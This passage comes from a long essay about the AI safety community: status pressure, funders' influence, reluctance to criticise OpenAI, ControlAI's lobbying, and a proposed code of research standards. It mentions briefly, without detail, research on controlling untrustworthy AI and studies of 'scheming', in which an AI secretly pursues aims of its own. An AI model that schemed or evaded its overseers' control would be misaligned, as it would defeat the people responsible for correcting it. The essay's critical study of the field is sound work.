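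It is hard to say how far this explains the community's behaviour. Ngo can reliably describe his own fear, but he mostly infers other people's from what they did. Wei Dai, a long-standing forum writer, puts more of the blame on people being bad at strategy and philosophy, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. In the comments, the head of an Anthropic team that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves said he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself, and that most of Christiano's arguments looked solid in retrospect. He wanted a careful estimate of what the work had done for safety before he would call it a mistake. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably estimate such things, and that his complaint was about how people had reasoned. He concedes that this leaves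 him unable to show that the researchers were wrong to do the work, and says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

Another commenter thought the junior researchers were copying others rather than acting out of fear. In this view, because nobody is in charge of the field, they take up whatever its most admired researcher is doing, often without that person's reasons for doing it. The commenter's example was research on keeping an untrustworthy AI under control, where many newcomers never learned why a leading researcher had taken it up. If this is right, status would still be the cause of the problem, but more courage would not help much.

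### Two early posts about OpenAI

Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, forum writers rarely asked in public whether OpenAI was making things worse. Ngo points to two posts that did, and the replies to both can still be read.

Hoffman (2017) wrote *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* just after Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became the main funder of AI safety work, granted OpenAI $30 million. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to four safety organisations combined, and it gave the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman argues that if OpenAI's research is on the path to superintelligence, a second strong laboratory deprives DeepMind of the lead that would have let it stop and check its work, and publishing the results helps competitors who may care less about safety. If the research is not on that path, OpenAI draws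 money, talent and attention away from people working on the real problem. Hoffman concludes that OpenAI makes humanity less safe in either case, provided that anything can be done now about the danger.

Hoffman also reported that he had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI. They often tried to construct the best case for it, but none would say that they themselves thought OpenAI as originally conceived was a good idea. One commenter thanked him for saying what a lot of people were presumably thinking, and suggested that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had too much status for anyone to feel comfortable correcting him. Hoffman's account is some of the better evidence that a private consensus went unspoken, but it relies on his memory of his own conversations, and people may agree more readily with a critic in person.

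The post is also polite. Hoffman calls the people involved good and describes Christiano, a former housemate, as one of the most careful thinkers he knows. He treats the affair as a puzzle about how good people's money came to do harm. Some readers defended OpenAI just as openly, arguing that one company with a monopoly on AI would be more dangerous than several, and that openness would let more people spot mistakes.

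Adam Shimi wrote the second post in August 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Friends had been asking Shimi whether OpenAI was increasing the existential risk from AI, and Shimi posted the question on LessWrong under roughly that title. A reader objected that it sounded like asking whether everyone at OpenAI was a moral monster. Shimi had meant to ask about consequences, not intentions, and changed the title to ask whether the work would *unintentionally* increase the risk. Other readers disliked the change. One thought people should be able to ask whether an organisation is causing harm without others assuming they think it evil. The same reader added that some people are in fact evil, and that nobody can find this out without asking. The first reader doubted that the forum really worked that way, and asked whether this was the issue to fight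 over.

Much of the discussion was about the title, but some people answered the question. One said that OpenAI's impact might well be negative, but praised its caution in releasing models and its support for safety researchers. Another said that public discussion was difficult because the people who know most are closest to the company and most careful about what they say, and because it is easy to name three OpenAI researchers who reduce the risk but very hard to name three who increase it. The same commenter also recommended that people who take safety seriously consider working at OpenAI.

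When Ngo reread the post in 2026, he found that he had given it a strong downvote, which counts as several ordinary ones. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and says he was horrified to see "how sycophantic my past self was". The admission is valuable because it goes against his interest, and because few people keep a record of when they helped to discourage a subject. But votes on LessWrong are anonymous, so this one could not have won him anyone's favour. He seems to have believed, at least partly, that the post would do harm, which is a different reason for silence from fear of what colleagues will think. The post also kept a positive score of 53, so his reaction was evidently not typical.

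Together, the two threads support a weaker claim than Ngo's. People could criticise OpenAI under their own names and be taken seriously, as long as they did it gently. Questions about motives were much harder to raise, and Ngo's charge is mainly about motives.

### Telling lawmakers about extinction

Gabriel Alfour makes a similar complaint about people who work on policy. According to his profile on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture with Connor Leahy in 2022 and advises the campaign group ControlAI. He designed the campaign whose success he reports, and he has raised money for ControlAI from donors who could have given it to the organisations he criticises.

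Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, says that policy groups worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians consider acceptable, because they see persuasion as their main difficulty. Before ControlAI began its campaign, experts warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some advised it to stick to "current issues". Alfour thinks that most lawmakers had never heard the argument. He divides the work into getting their attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He says that persuasion is the easiest step because politicians also want to avoid extinction.

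Alfour argues that few people plainly warned the public and lawmakers about the danger because the safety community always had a more comfortable alternative to offer. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a developer's safety team or an organisation that tests models, a policy specialist can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to officials, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Each choice is defensible, but Alfour notes that all of them avoid giving a plain warning and keep people on good terms with friends at the developers. He thinks that, as a result, the public and the elites heard about the danger ten years too late.

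ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year. By February 2026, 112 had supported its campaign, which warns of extinction and calls for binding regulation. In January 2026 the House of Lords held one debate on extinction risk from AI and another on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence, and Alfour credits the campaign with both.

These figures contradict the claim that politicians could not hear about extinction, since more than a hundred of them heard about it and signed a statement. The figures are much less informative about how lawmakers in general would react. ControlAI finds politicians by cold email, so the 150 it briefed are those who agreed to a meeting, and Alfour doesn't say how many ignored the email or declined. If all the supporters were among those briefed, about three-quarters of the politicians briefed signed, but these politicians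 were probably more sympathetic than their colleagues to begin with.

A sceptical reader of the essay counted about 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 legislators, roughly 5% of its 650 seats. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the MPs and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes and data centres. A separate parliamentary motion critical of AI had recently attracted 33 MPs, so a few dozen signatures may not be hard to get. The head of a French group that does similar work, however, found the total impressive.

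A politician also risks very little by signing a statement. As another commenter put it, attention and information may be enough to get a signature, but lawmakers have to be really convinced to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour agreed that politicians had signed statements but had not passed such laws. He wants to build a series of increasingly difficult public commitments, starting with signatures.

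Nor has anyone compared ControlAI's method with the quieter ones. The campaign began after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and after the heads of three developers had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the evidence Alfour says he shares most often. The approach may have worked because respected people had already said the same thing, and it is hard to know whether it would have worked in 2018. Lake's speech also drew on experiments by Apollo, one of the testing organisations that Alfour treats as a distraction.

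ControlAI had earlier tried the usual methods. It campaigned on the EU's AI Act and on deepfakes, and Alfour says this was partly to get its funding started. He ends the essay by asking readers who instinctively object that a signature isn't regulation to consider why that was their first thought, but the objection is a good one whatever their reason for raising it.

Alfour and Leahy had already made the moral argument in October 2023. They described people who wanted AI development to stop but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible, so that officials would keep taking them seriously. These people usually avoided saying anything false, but Alfour and Leahy still called the practice lying, because it predictably misled listeners about what the speaker believed. They attributed it to cowardice. The charge fits someone who tells a minister that voluntary testing is enough while privately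 expecting it to fail, but it fits less well when an adviser supports a modest rule, says that it isn't enough, and doesn't bring up extinction at every meeting.

Writers at Alfour's own start-up, Conjecture, had also held back. In early 2023 their essay *AGI in sight* told readers that things were worse than it described. They considered "niceness norms" often harmful and naive, but expected to be punished heavily for breaking them if they said more. They also feared legal trouble, since their employer could be seen as a competitor of the companies they were discussing. They asked readers to question staff at those companies and share the answers. Their commercial position makes the norm look more reasonable than they allow, because a company's unproven accusations against its rivals deserve some suspicion.

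### What grant-makers would pay for

Grant-makers can discourage an argument without ever objecting to it, if applicants believe that making it will count against them. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been by far the largest funder in the field, and its critics say that its caution made everyone who hoped for its money cautious too.

The most detailed complaint comes from a forum writer whose own organisation the foundation had stopped funding. The writer claims that the foundation avoids people who might say something strange or controversial, or who might embarrass its main donor or the donor's political allies. In this account, the foundation never states the rule because doing so would cause the same embarrassment, and applicants learn it by receiving less funding. The writer thought that criticising OpenAI had become safe after the company's board tried and failed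 to remove Altman in November 2023, because the foundation had no goodwill left there to protect. The writer considered criticism of Anthropic slightly risky. Mixing praise with complaint was acceptable, but telling the company that it was harmful and ought to stop was not.

A second critic objected less to playing politics but thought the foundation had done it badly. This critic had seen it try to block or restrain several people who wanted to explain the danger plainly to policymakers, and expected it to reply that they were too inexperienced. The critic conceded that people who understood the argument often knew little about government, and said that the blocking had become less severe. In the critic's view, the foundation had impeded plain warnings, and officials and journalists distrusted it anyway.

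Both critics report what they inferred or heard. Someone else in the discussion doubted that there was a blacklist, and pointed out that the foundation employed only two people to make technical grants and had few promising projects to choose from. Some organisations had also declined its money to avoid conflicts of interest. Not every donor shunned critics. By Ngo's account, the investor Jaan Tallinn gave money to some of Hoffman's collaborators, though not to Hoffman, in recognition of their work. The claim most worth checking is that applicants censor themselves, which they could do even if the foundation had never punished anyone.

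### The case for restraint

People who chose respectability often say that a speaker can raise only a few strange ideas before listeners stop taking them seriously. An official who has never thought about AI may accept one unfamiliar idea from an adviser but not five, and an adviser who starts with the end of the world may not get to the proposal about reporting accidents. The worry had some basis. Under Hoffman's post, a commenter described an acquaintance in a leading machine-learning group who was more afraid of being murdered by people from LessWrong than of superintelligence. The commenter wanted the community to stop saying "singularity", to find a less silly example than an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and perhaps to recruit the actor Jon Hamm. Another reader, who worked in machine learning, said that colleagues did discuss superintelligence seriously over lunch.

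ControlAI's results suggest that by 2025 policy groups could speak more openly without losing credibility than many of them believed. The results don't show that the groups had misjudged this five years earlier. But a reputation for soundness takes a long time to earn, and someone who keeps waiting for a better moment to speak may never do so.

Researchers who criticise a developer may also lose access to it. A safety researcher on the staff can run experiments on models that outsiders never see and argue against a dangerous decision before it happens. One commenter on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), a partial defence of the company by a then employee, thought that trading Open Philanthropy's money for a board seat and the promotion of safety-minded staff had been a pretty good way to have an effect. The same commenter was troubled that some former employees had signed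 agreements not to disparage OpenAI, since the best-informed critics might then be missing from the discussion. Under such agreements, insiders who stay quiet to keep their access may be unable to share what they learned even after they leave.

The board seat gave the safety community some power. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, but two years later other directors with ties to the community helped to dismiss Altman. He returned within a week, after staff and investors sided with him. The directors had given the public almost no explanation. This was one failure under unusual conditions, but it suggests that influence inside a company is hard to use when nobody outside has heard the complaint.

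Public criticism can also divide people who broadly agree. The LessWrong essay *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* warns that movements often fall into infighting, in which people who look like allies to outsiders publicly call each other wrong and largely cancel out each other's message. Some people also fear that AI safety will become one political party's cause and that the other party will then oppose it on principle. Ngo's essay shows how easily this could happen. Partway through, it turns from safety research to what he calls ideological control of chatbots and expresses sympathy for Musk's plan to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", at which point many Democrats would stop reading. Caution can polarise too. Both critics of Open Philanthropy complained that it would not fund groups on the political right, which they thought made AI policy work lean left.

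The charity norm has the best defence, because outsiders are poor judges of motive and an accusation of bad faith is hard to take back. Ngo deliberately set the norm partly aside in his essay, and had to retract a claim that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was unwilling to hold back even an OpenAI paper on how performance improves with scale. He withdrew it when he saw further evidence. He also corrects a published history of DeepMind that listed Christiano among the supporters of OpenAI's aggressive scaling. Christiano told him that this was wrong, but someone who had read only the book could have cited it to blame Christiano for a position he didn't hold.

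A commenter in turn called ControlAI's deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that Alfour had run it in bad faith, as a way to slow AI down for other reasons. Alfour replied that the arguments were in the campaign's report and that the commenter had never sent him any counterarguments. The exchange could not have settled what Alfour believed at the time of the campaign.

People can follow the norm and still criticise what organisations do. After Shimi changed the title, people could discuss OpenAI's effects while assuming that its staff meant well. That kind of charity does little harm. Ngo's argument is stronger when people repeatedly make the same convenient mistake and their colleagues excuse it as honest error every time. Eventually the pattern becomes evidence about motive, and a community that never allows anyone to mention it will keep trusting the wrong people.

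### Retrospectives, cruxes and credit for restraint

Ngo wants three changes, none of which depends on knowing what people privately thought. The first is for influential people to publish candid accounts of what they got right and wrong. Christiano has written one about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he helped develop that trains models on people's ratings of their answers and made chatbots much more useful. Ngo gives him some credit for the account but finds it defensive. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, came closest to a candid account when he explained his move to the British government's AI institute. Irving thought the arguments for doing safety work at AI developers were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Most of the field's other leading figures have published no such account.

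Researchers who are candid about their reasoning expose themselves to closer scrutiny. Ngo could examine Christiano so closely because Christiano had written down his reasoning for years, and Ngo acknowledges that others influenced events in ways that left less of a record. People who see this may decide to write less. Retrospectives will probably remain rare unless readers treat an honest admission better than silence, and how they respond to Ngo's own admission about the downvote is a fair test of whether they will.

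The second change is for people to state in advance the beliefs a decision depends on, which forum writers call cruxes, and later say publicly whether those beliefs held up. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to push capabilities forward at Anthropic, staff and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began to do so. He prefers statements from individuals because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement. This is the most practical of the three changes. A researcher joining a developer could write down what would make them leave, and a policy group could say when it would start mentioning extinction to ministers. Anyone can check a dated statement later without guessing at motives. The statement has to be specific, because someone who wrote "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" could stay indefinitely without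 clearly breaking it.

The Anthropic team leader who replied to Ngo said he uses a simpler test, which is whether he would be glad for every developer to know about his research. If so, the research is probably not meant to help Anthropic win. He admitted that he had been publishing less and that this might be a bad sign, though some of the unpublished work was dull and some contained company secrets.

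Ngo's third proposal is to give credit to people who turn down money, prestige or power. He mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which for a time kept its research private by default for fear of speeding up AI. He also mentions a researcher known as Janus, who noticed, more than a year before it became widely known, that models do better when prompted to reason in steps. As Ngo understands it, Janus kept fairly quiet about the discovery for the same reason. He warns against treating generosity as a substitute for this kind of evidence. For example, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried promised to give away a fortune and was later convicted of fraud.

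Jan Kulveit, who runs a research group in Prague, pointed out in reply that such restraint is nearly invisible. Anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept it secret. One commenter suggested posting a cryptographic fingerprint of the idea, which reveals nothing at the time but lets the writer prove later what they knew. Another had considered this and given up, because proving that the idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, all for something they had decided not to do. Ngo's retracted claim about Amodei shows the same difficulty, because Ngo had blamed someone for lacking restraint without knowing everything that had happened in private.

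People could begin with job offers, which are easier to verify than ideas. Ngo hopes that a few leaders who behave well will make it easier for others to do the same, much as the first speakers do in Granovetter's model. He doesn't expect to change the whole community. He also says that readers should be more sceptical of his advice because he has money and prestige from OpenAI.

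## The view that the safety community penalises doubt about its own beliefs

Doubt can be awkward to express among people who work on AI safety. A member of the community might think extinction very unlikely, expect human-level AI in several decades when colleagues expect it in a few years, or see little use in the research of admired colleagues. Critics say that people with these doubts lose standing because the community hires, funds and listens to those who share its main beliefs.

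An organiser of effective altruist events in San Francisco kept meeting recent graduates who introduced themselves by explaining why they were or weren't working on AI. The organiser wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was fine not to work on AI. In the comments, the organiser admitted to leaving a stronger opinion out of the post for fear of downvotes, which was that enough people were probably working on AI already. One thread doesn't show how common this is, but the case is clearer than most because the organiser stated both the hidden opinion and the reason for hiding it.

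### Four places where the community produces knowledge

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) is the fullest academic account of how the community forms its beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who were colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, wrote the paper. A talk announcement from the center also mentions a companion project on how alignment researchers work.

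In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said the study began in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried was putting a lot of money into the field. She had noticed a tight-knit group of people, well placed in universities and industry, and wanted to see what the money would do for them. She thought that even if the group dissolved within a year, the study would show how a wave of excitement about AI can shape people's lives and careers. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

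Ahmed and colleagues describe safety researchers, effective altruists and people concerned with humanity's long-term future as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four settings in which its members produce knowledge: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

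They illustrate the result with an imagined computer science student. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about the future of AI. The student is persuaded and decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The student has done nothing unreasonable, but nearly everything the student knows about the danger has come from one group of people.

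The four sites reinforce one another. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon gives people a reason to change careers, and career advice directs them to safety research. The papers they write appear on the forums, where forecasters read them and adjust their estimates. Prizes show everyone which questions the funders care about and pay outsiders to work on them.

The study is descriptive, so it can't show that any of this causes people to believe in the danger. Forums and funders may have taught people to worry, or people who were already worried may have built the forums to find one another. To tell which, researchers would have to record what newcomers believed before they joined and follow those who left. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the safety community is more closed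 than other young fields whose members train one another and compete for the same grants.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott examined effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, which allows a partial comparison between AI safety and other fields. They concluded that this work involved "various and contested ambitions" to direct research and redraw the boundaries of expert communities. If the same ambitions appear in work on tropical diseases, they probably don't come from beliefs about AI.

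Ahmed is a critic of the community. She spoke to Hendrix of the "manufactured urgency of AI safety", and in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* she objects that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field. Her study appeared in a journal issue whose editors had gathered papers that were proving hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had often complained that the papers were too negative about the AI community, so the contributors reviewed one another's work. People who largely agreed with the papers therefore assessed them, which is a reason to check the study's evidence with care.

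### How a community comes to consist of believers

A consensus can form without anyone punishing doubters. Suppose that 100 students take an introductory course on AI risk and it convinces 50 of them. If 40 of the convinced students stay in the field but only 10 of the doubters do, four-fifths of those who stay are believers. Suppose those who stay teach the next course and, because most of the teachers are now believers, it convinces 70 of 100 students. If believers and doubters leave at the same rates as before, about nine-tenths of the students who stay from the second course will be believers.

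Some of this selection is harmless. For example, few people who think cancer is trivial become oncologists. Selection becomes a problem when someone cites agreement among those who stayed as independent evidence of the danger, because a survey of safety researchers would produce a high estimate even if the doubters who left had the better arguments.

Supporters of the movement who recruit for the field have noticed the problem. One university organiser, still learning the technical side, was wary of "cargo-culting" arguments about AI risk to newcomers, meaning repeating them without fully understanding them. A forum essay on outreach warned that some participants come to believe AI risk is important without understanding why or encountering strong counterarguments. Another organiser thought that pressure to reach a set conclusion would select for people willing to believe things without thinking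 hard.

Funding and hiring strengthen the selection. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, and a small circle of like-minded donors also pays for much of the training of new researchers. Recruiters prefer to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet", whereas someone familiar needs much less checking. Hiring familiar people saves time but favours applicants who live in the same cities and go to the same parties.

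Some recipients do not share the funders' beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's foundation to buy time off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She also said that forum users sometimes advised one another to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. An outsider may count several projects funded by one donor as separate opinions. The philosophical blog post *Epistemics part 1 introduction* adds that prizes and university institutes can make a line of argument look more authoritative than it is. Its examples include $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium. But it calls itself a sketch and doesn't try to measure the effect.

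Organisations can also become more cautious about hiring people who are less worried about AI risk. After three people from one research organisation became involved in a new AI start-up, *casebash's Shortform* called for forecasting and evaluation groups to take more care over whom they employ. It accepted that these groups need a range of views to counter bias, but such a call gives applicants who think the danger is small a reason not to say so in interviews. This is separate from the hostility that founders of AI companies sometimes face.

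### How status decides what counts as good research

The most serious version of the complaint is that safety researchers judge work by who approves of it. Approval and reputation could then reinforce each other in a loop:

1. A well-known researcher says that a line of work is promising.
2. Newcomers, who can't yet judge for themselves, take it up. Training programmes and grant-makers pay for it, partly because someone so respected supports it.
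3. The resulting papers go onto forums where established writers' votes count for most. People who did well at this kind of work help to select the next recruits.
4. All this activity looks like evidence that the work is good, which makes the well-known researcher seem far-sighted.
5. The researcher's next opinion carries more weight, and more newcomers follow it.

Everyone involved in this loop can be sincere. It also exists in older sciences, where senior professors decide which theses and grants go ahead, but in those fields a failed experiment can fairly quickly embarrass a famous supporter of the idea it tested. Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether a system far more capable than people would escape control, so safety researchers have to rely more on judgment, and therefore on the people whose judgment they trust.

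Critics' most common example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts inside an AI model compute. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calling the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributing it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that the new arrivals ignore its conferences and rediscover its methods.

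These remarks support the second step of the loop better than the other steps. They show that informed people think fashion and money drew researchers in, but they don't show that the work is poor. In December 2025 Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability research. That could be the field correcting itself, or other researchers could now leave the subject because a prestigious company has cut back. Which it is depends on whether they read the company's reasons and found them convincing.

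Votes and membership rules matter for the third step. Arepo (2022) argued in *Revisiting the karma system* that the Effective Altruism Forum's weighted votes worsen groupthink by letting a small number of users decide which posts others see. Defenders had answered that a writer's voting power grows much more slowly than their karma score. Arepo described the post as "grumpy, not committed", and did not count whose posts had lost visibility.

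The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong for technical work, is stricter. Authors have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. One user predicted that outside researchers would react badly to learning that they could take part only by posting on a forum about rationality and hoping a member would promote the post. The rule keeps out a lot of rubbish, but it also means that someone who thinks the members' basic assumptions are wrong needs those members' approval to say so there.

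A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer raises a similar worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. It compares these studies with research fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language, where enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. It also notes that a small, overlapping group of people, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the scheming papers. The critics take the danger seriously, and they ask for better experiments, which a believer could accept.

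### What doubters report

Doubters' accounts describe what the pressure feels like but don't show how common it is. Doubters who were treated well have little reason to write about it, and most of those who do write are anonymous or describe events that nobody else can check.

One forum writer, after several years of meeting effective altruists who work on AI safety, said they tend to assume that a doubter hasn't seriously engaged with the arguments, reasons badly, is evil, or is frightened and trying to cope. They usually open by asking "what's your threat model?", meaning how AI will cause disaster, which leaves little room for someone who doubts that it will. The writer admitted that the post rested on "vibes". A newcomer to the field said much of it matched their first impressions. Another reader objected that people at an international conference on safe and ethical AI had been cautious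 and worried about many other problems too. The writer agreed, and limited the criticism to effective altruists who work on AI safety.

Outsiders at the movement's events have a milder complaint. People at its conferences often meet for a few minutes to discuss what they do. A long-time participant had heard from many attendees that these meetings turned into career advice that hinted they were probably working on the wrong thing, and that this often made them less interested in returning. The account is second-hand, but the participant supported the movement and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

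A reader who identified as a "normie" commented on Transformer's article about the safety community's insularity that people inside safety organisations who don't accept "doom thinking" are made to feel "crazy or ostracized". The comment names no organisation and describes no incident. A former enthusiast for effective altruism gave a fuller account of drifting away from the movement. The writer thought talk of AGI had "gotten completely out of hand", disagreed with forecasts that it would arrive soon, and now disagreed with most of what the movement was about. The writer had less reason to stay once the movement's focus had shifted to a subject whose importance they doubted, but nobody had driven them out.

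Dissenting from the community can take preparation. Before arguing against deferring to its consensus on practical questions about people and institutions, a safety researcher at Oxford listed their own credentials: most of their recent friends were effective altruists, they gave AI a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, and they had read LessWrong's founding essays and mostly liked them. The stated purpose was to stop readers from explaining the disagreement away, which a critic without those credentials would have had to do through the argument alone.

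### Why an unanswered objection may deserve no answer

The community also pays for criticism. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI, or that a panel of outside forecasters found informative. After the bankruptcy, Beckstead, who had announced the competition, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy later held a contest for work on its own views about AI and received 135 submissions. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on a forecasting tournament, partly because it was interested in challenges to the views behind its grants. Effective altruist groups have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of the movement.

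Few communities invite this much argument against themselves, and the forum post that said doubters were unfairly dismissed ended with a positive score. But a prize rewards a finished essay on a question the funder chose, and the funder often picks the judges. Winning one also doesn't show that a sceptic could get a permanent job. One side sees the $1.5 million prize as a sign of openness, but *Epistemics part 1 introduction* lists it among the ways money distorts debate.

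Experts can also say in their defence that they needn't reopen basic questions in every conversation. A workshop on testing models for dangerous abilities would achieve little if each session began by debating whether those abilities matter. One commenter on the San Francisco post went further, arguing that finding the case for AI risk unconvincing was no excuse for ignoring the subject. The commenter said doubters should write up their objections, because if they were right, the community was misdirecting billions of dollars. Another commenter asked whether people who doubted the movement's global health work had the same duty. The demand is partly fair, but it makes doubt harder than belief, because students who reject the argument are expected to publish a refutation first, while those who accept it can simply apply for a job.

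The community is also less united than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the community should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims, but more of them opposed such views than the interviewer had expected. Outsiders may therefore overestimate the consensus, as students at Vassar overestimated how liberal their peers were. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and established experts can disagree more safely than applicants. Some interviewees also named a lack of independent thought as one of the field's mistakes.

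Some critics get no reply because their arguments are weak, or are about who paid for a paper rather than its experiments. Critics also decline to engage with the safety community. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that the futurist vision he attributes to the community was "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong". Safety researchers who ignore Metcalf may likewise think that replying isn't worth their time.

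A reader who can't settle the technical dispute can still look at how the community handles it. When the community is right to ignore an objection, someone has usually already answered it in writing. A researcher who says that an objection is old and refuted should be able to point to a refutation that addresses the objection in a form the critic would recognise. That answer may be wrong, but a newcomer can read both sides.

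Another way to test this view is to compare how people treat bad arguments for and against the community's beliefs. One forum critic complained about the model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. According to the critic, the scenario's team answered objections to the model by saying that a bad model was better than none, and a careers organisation then promoted the scenario as "research-based". If readers who accept this model would reject an equally rough one that predicted slow progress, their standard depends on the conclusion. And if people ignore an outsider's published objection for years, then take it seriously when a famous insider repeats it, its quality probably wasn't the reason they ignored it.

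### A proposed code for safety research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes rules that would make safety research depend less on trust. The paper starts from the premise that most AI researchers show what a system can do, whereas safety researchers need to show what it won't do, even when someone tries to provoke it. A good average result gives little reassurance if the rare failures are catastrophic.

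The code has eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans and materials, report failures along with successes, match their claims to their evidence and have other teams test the important claims. They would also keep data and models available for later checking, invite attempts to break their results, maintain a list of what they don't know, and separate conjecture from fact. The obligations grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label guesses and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet nearly every obligation. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially secret material, but a committee with named members would have to record why.

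Some of these rules answer the complaints about status and funding directly. Others barely touch them:

| Complaint | Nearest rule in the code | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by famous researchers stands in for quality | Another team tries to break major safety claims, some of them chosen by lottery | Which topics attract money and students in the first place |
| Projects play down who pays for them | Papers disclose funding, conflicts of interest and privileged access to models | Friendships, shared houses and informal forum posts |
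| Members fall into groupthink | Published critiques, devil's advocates and audits by people from other disciplines | The scoring guide awards no points for devil's advocates |
| Guesses about the future harden into fact | Authors label conjecture and list their uncertainties | Forecasts that nobody presents as research |
| Newcomers hear mainly from believers, and doubters leave | None | Recruitment, teaching and hiring |

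Navaie's list of principles ends with "epistemic hygiene", which includes devil's advocates and outside audits. In the guide that reviewers would use to score papers, the eighth principle is instead "decision relevance", which asks whether the authors explain how officials should use the result. The principle on organised scepticism also changes, from a duty to publish criticism of the research to a standard that mostly awards points for attacking the AI system under study. A team could therefore earn full marks on both principles without hearing from anyone who rejects its assumptions.

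Navaie also tried out the ideas on a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie scored all ten alone. Because the sample is so small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The pilot also has no comparison group, and Navaie says independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too, so the result doesn't show that safety researchers are unusually lax.

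A separate trial of the scoring guide covered eight influential papers, and a second person scored three of them. The two scorers agreed on 83% of those scores, which suggests that others could use the guide. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published figures put three of the four groups between 0.75 and 1 out of 2. A score of 1 means that a team checked its own work thoroughly without outside replication, so these papers had done some checking, but not the independent verification that the code requires.

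Any developer that adopted the rules alone would be at a disadvantage, because it would publish more and invite attacks while its competitors did neither. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require compliance for important safety claims, regulators to write similar requirements into existing rules, and funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. The funding proposal would do most to interrupt the status loop, because it would pay people to show that a respected researcher is wrong.

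The paperwork could also shut out the people whose criticism the field lacks. A large company can hire someone to document its experiments and arrange a replication, while an independent sceptic may have neither the money nor access to the model. Navaie acknowledges this and suggests free computing time and help with preparing materials. Navaie names no conference, funder or developer that has adopted the code, and none appears to have announced that it will. Navaie calls the code a proposal that still needs validation, and plans to end that validation with a trial at an organisation willing to use it.

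## The view that challenge-driven discussion rewards the wrong behaviour

Navaie wants researchers to attack one another's results more often, as they already do on forums. There, someone makes a claim, someone else publicly challenges them to defend it, and readers judge both people by the reply. Critics of this challenge-driven discussion say it teaches people to attack ideas instead of developing them, to stay vague, to answer the loudest critic, and to drop true arguments that are hard to defend quickly. No single writer appears to have made the whole case. It is reconstructed from several people's complaints about different disputes, and those people don't all agree with one another.

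### The price of a reply

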